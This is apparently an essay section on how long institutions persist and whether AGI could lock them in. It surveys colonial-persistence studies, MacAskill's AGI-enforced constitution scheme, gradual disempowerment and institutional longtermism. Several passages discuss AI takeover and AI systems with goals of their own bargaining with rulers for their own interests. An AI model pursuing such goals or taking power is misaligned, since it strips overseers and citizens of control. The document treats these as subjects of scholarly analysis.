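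Rich countries can afford better institutions, so comparing institutions with incomes directly would be misleading. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson instead used the death rates of early European soldiers, sailors and clergy in the colonies to predict how well each country protects property today, and compared those predictions with incomes. By their estimate, the difference in protection between Nigeria and Chile would make Chile about seven times as rich as Nigeria, compared with the actual figure of about eleven times in 1995.

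Melissa Dell (2010) studied the mita, a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared Peruvian districts just inside the mita's boundary with those just outside. About two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed around 25% less, and stunted growth among children was about six percentage points more common. She attributes part of the gap to large landowners, who were more common outside the boundary and got roads built there.

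These would be very large effects, but both studies have problems. David Albouy found that 36 of the 64 colonies were assigned death rates from other countries. Settlers may also have brought skills and schooling, which could have made a colony rich whatever its institutions.

A broader criticism is that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* showed that standard tests can find a strong link between two sets of random numbers if each varies gradually from place to place. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 well-known studies, including the two above, and the effects typically fell by more than half.

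In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) gave each of 250 imaginary towns unrelated "historical" and "modern" values, and repeated this many times. A standard test should find a link by mistake about 5% of the time, but it did so 38% of the time. When they re-tested a leading result from each of 30 studies with better methods, only two remained significant at the 5% level. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one region.

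Conley and Kelly do not claim to have disproved any particular study. An effect may be real even if the data are too poor to measure it. Dell compares neighbours, which partly protects her estimate against broad trends, but similarities between those neighbours could still make it look more precise than it is.

Even if Dell's estimate is right, two centuries is very short compared with the millions of years that concern Bostrom and Ord. It could still be long enough if institutions are about to become permanent. If a reform's effect halves every 200 years, 84% of it remains after 50 years. If there is a 10% chance that the institutions existing at that point become permanent, the reform's expected permanent effect is about 8% of its original size, instead of practically nothing. Whether institutions last long enough to shape the far future therefore depends less on colonial history than on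 how likely they are to become permanent soon.

### How could AI make an institution permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could create such a moment. They call a feature of civilisation locked in once it has far fewer long-run possibilities than before. A locked-in government could therefore still change, but only within narrow limits.

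Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how a government could use their method to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the army and the police, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
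3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A computer can use copies to repair errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and once a year the system corrects every copy to match the majority. The table shows how long it takes, on average, for most of the copies to become corrupted in the same year.

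| Number of copies | Average time until most copies fail together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 9 | 80 million years |

This assumes that the copies fail independently. If the developers misunderstood which goals they were training the AGI to pursue, every copy would share the mistake, and the system would preserve it just as reliably.

Copying also protects only the goals and not the power to pursue them, since an enemy could still destroy every copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume a "dominant institution", one whose military and economic power nobody can challenge. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), object that no such institution has ever existed. Whether one could emerge is a political question, and they think that the elections, divided powers and individual rights of liberal democracies are good at preventing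 one from emerging.

A country might be able to use the method at home without dominating the world. Two countries could also sign a treaty that their armed AI systems would enforce, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. These arrangements would be less secure than a dominant institution, because an outsider might overthrow them.

### What would have to stop changing?

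No government in history has been permanent, but MacAskill argues that governments have fallen for particular reasons, most of which advanced technology could remove. The table shows which causes of change each of his mechanisms would remove.

| Why institutions have changed | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Later officials reinterpret or ignore the rules | An AGI enforces the rules as the founders meant them |
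| Rulers die | Rulers live indefinitely or make digital copies of themselves |
| Children reject their parents' values | People choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their children |
| People change their minds | People alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable |
| Inventions and disasters upset the existing order | Little remains to be invented, and AI predicts most disasters |
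| Rivals force a country to adapt | One country or group holds most of the world's power |
| Conquerors replace governments | Defence becomes much easier than attack, perhaps between star systems |

A dictator with several of these technologies would need few police. If he could design his subjects, he could make them want him to rule. The same technologies could also stop a fairly decent society from improving. Parents who were sure of their own morals might choose children who would never question those morals, and later generations would then stop correcting the mistakes of earlier ones.

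A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty, and so on.

This works only if each stage is safer than the last. A government with a constant 10% chance of falling at each stage will almost certainly fall eventually. If it halves that chance at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

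MacAskill thinks that even the American founders may have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence and wrote those values into institutions enforced by AGI, an eighteenth-century constitution would have shaped the far future. Half-lives estimated from earlier history would then have been a poor guide to its importance.

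#### A third of the uncertainty

MacAskill estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as variance. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

MacAskill's estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. It depends partly on AGI arriving this century, and when he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave that a 90% chance on one definition of AGI. The estimate also covers changes in values and in who holds power, which he considers more important than whether a particular regime survives. The third therefore can't all be attributed to institutions.

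An event can also settle the future without giving anyone a useful way to influence it. If two countries were racing to build AGI and nobody could tell whose victory would be better, the result might greatly reduce the variance in how the future could go, but a reformer wouldn't know which side to help. A political reform is worth making for its permanent effects only if people have some idea of which effects would be good.

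#### Is extinction an exception?

People who think the effects of institutions fade usually make an exception for extinction, because it lasts for ever. MacAskill thinks the case for this exception is weaker if another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

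These probabilities are little more than guesses, but MacAskill has a better argument that doesn't need them. AI systems that took over from humanity would probably build their own civilisation. So anyone who thinks we can't predict which of two civilisations will turn out better has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. But if they can judge that a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be worse than a human one, it is hard to see why they could never make a similar judgement about two human governments.

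### What happens when a state no longer needs its citizens?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems became cheaper and better at most tasks, firms and ministries would gradually replace their staff through separate decisions, often for sensible reasons.

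Governments would then raise most of their money by taxing AI profits rather than wages, and would lose much of their reason to educate citizens or listen to them. The owners of AI systems could spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that favoured further automation. As AI systems made more decisions about what to buy and build, markets would also respond less to what people wanted. Taxes could still keep people alive, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that taxes would do much else for them.

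They compare such a government to a rentier state, which can ignore its citizens because it lives on income from a resource such as oil. If they are right, today's democracies will fade much as the durability claim predicts. But people might never regain their influence, so how democracies fade could still matter forever.

#### Why Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to cope

Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates how democracies respond to trouble. Marx also identified real dangers in a new economy, including low wages and concentrated wealth. He did not foresee that voters would demand a welfare state, which helped prevent the crisis he expected. Goldstein and Salib expect a similar response to AI, and probably a stronger one, because most people, rather than a poor minority, would need help.

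If AI made an economy ten times as large and wages fell to zero, a 10% tax would be enough to replace everyone's present income, so money would not be the obstacle. The recipients would still be customers, so companies would still have a reason to make what people wanted.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of the rentier state requires income from abroad that only a few people help to collect. In a typical oil state, the government owns the oil, whereas a government that taxed its citizens' AI systems would depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would seize it and share out the profits. Norway's government remains responsive to its voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

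Goldstein and Salib are also unsure that human work would become worthless. If AI systems didn't have time to do all the valuable work, employers might pay people well to do the rest. But wages could still fall below what people need to live on if AI systems competed with people for scarce resources, such as energy.

#### Does the reply assume that democracy survives?

Most of this reply works only if voters still control the government, so that a leader needs a majority's support to stay in office, as selectorate theory assumes. Suppose a president who loses an election needs the help of a thousand officers and officials to stay in power, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops him. His chance of success is about 0.004%. If an automated army reduces the number of people he needs to ten, his chance rises to about 90%. He would then have little reason to give the voters anything.

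Refusing to pay tax would be a weak threat against such a government, because it could seize a data centre more easily than a worker's skill, and loyal AI systems could run the centre. Goldstein and Salib themselves think voters could easily take over a company that owned all the AI. A government that had stopped listening to voters could do the same to anyone who withheld tax.

Norway is only a partial test for a similar reason. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so it shows that a democracy can survive a large change in where its money comes from. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and full automation would end that need too.

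Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if elites no longer had to fear a revolt. They suggest that technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons, or that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring. Bostrom fears that such weapons could devastate civilisation, and governments might respond to them with the surveillance he describes. AI systems that bargained with a ruler would do so for their own interests, which might not include the voters', and systems completely loyal to the ruler wouldn't bargain at all.

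Their answer to lock-in has a similar gap. They find it hard to see why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create a dominant institution, but one could arise without those groups' agreement. One country could turn a small lead in AI into overwhelming military power, as MacAskill expects, and elections inside that country would not restore the balance between states.

Goldstein and Salib add that locked-in values might not matter much, because efficient markets can make even selfish people better off. This argument depends on the markets remaining well governed and on measuring welfare by how far people get what they prefer. By that measure, the subjects of a dictator who had designed them to love him would have very high welfare. Goldstein and Salib accept that lock-in would be more worrying under other theories of welfare.

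Their reply still somewhat weakens the argument for gradual disempowerment. People would not automatically lose their influence when their labour lost its value, because a democracy could use its laws to spread the ownership of AI and the wealth it produced. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues need a reason to think that voters would fail to do this while they still had the power. One possible reason is that each step towards automation would seem harmless, so voters might not notice the danger until it was too late to resist. Democracy might well survive the change if citizens secured control over armies and AI systems before their labour lost its value, but the longer they waited, the more they would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

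Elections could also survive without keeping people in control. The Roman Senate kept meeting for centuries after emperors had taken most of its power. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib consider capping the share of votes that AI systems may cast, or denying the vote to systems that only do what their owners want. They suggest putting such rules in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

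### Should institutions care more about the far future than individuals do?

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, defend institutional longtermism, the view that people should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when they judge institutions. They think the case for this may be stronger than the case for judging individual acts the same way. One reason is that institutions are large. The United States federal government alone planned to spend about $6 trillion in 2022. Good institutions also help against many dangers at once, including some nobody has thought of yet. They tend to reproduce themselves, and AI might make them more powerful and lasting.

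The case for acting through institutions may also avoid some common moral objections. A person who gives money to AI safety research has only a tiny chance of making a difference, so the gift may be worthwhile only if a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain. By that reasoning, a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people is better than saving a hundred for sure, because it saves a thousand on average. Many people find this conclusion absurd. A government that regulates AI has a much better chance of changing the outcome, so it can justify its decision without this reasoning.

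Moral demands can also be too great for a person who has a family to look after and a life of their own. Schmidt and Barrett think this matters less for institutions. People generally accept that a parent may put their own children first, but they expect a legislator to ignore friends and family when drafting a law.

Schmidt and Barrett make clear that the comparison doesn't imply that everyone who cares about the far future should go into politics. A parliament may have a good chance of reducing a risk, but one campaigner usually has a very small chance of changing what parliament does, so the campaigner's decision can still depend on tiny probabilities.

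Schmidt and Barrett are also more confident about the next few thousand years than about the next few million. Like Thorstad, they think reducing extinction risk has enormous value over the longest periods only if the risk later falls very low. For the shorter period, they suggest making institutions better at improving themselves, through experiments and learning, rather than trying to design the best possible government now. After a thousand years, little might remain of such an institution's original rules, but it might still have done a great deal of good, because each generation would have inherited a better government than it otherwise would have.
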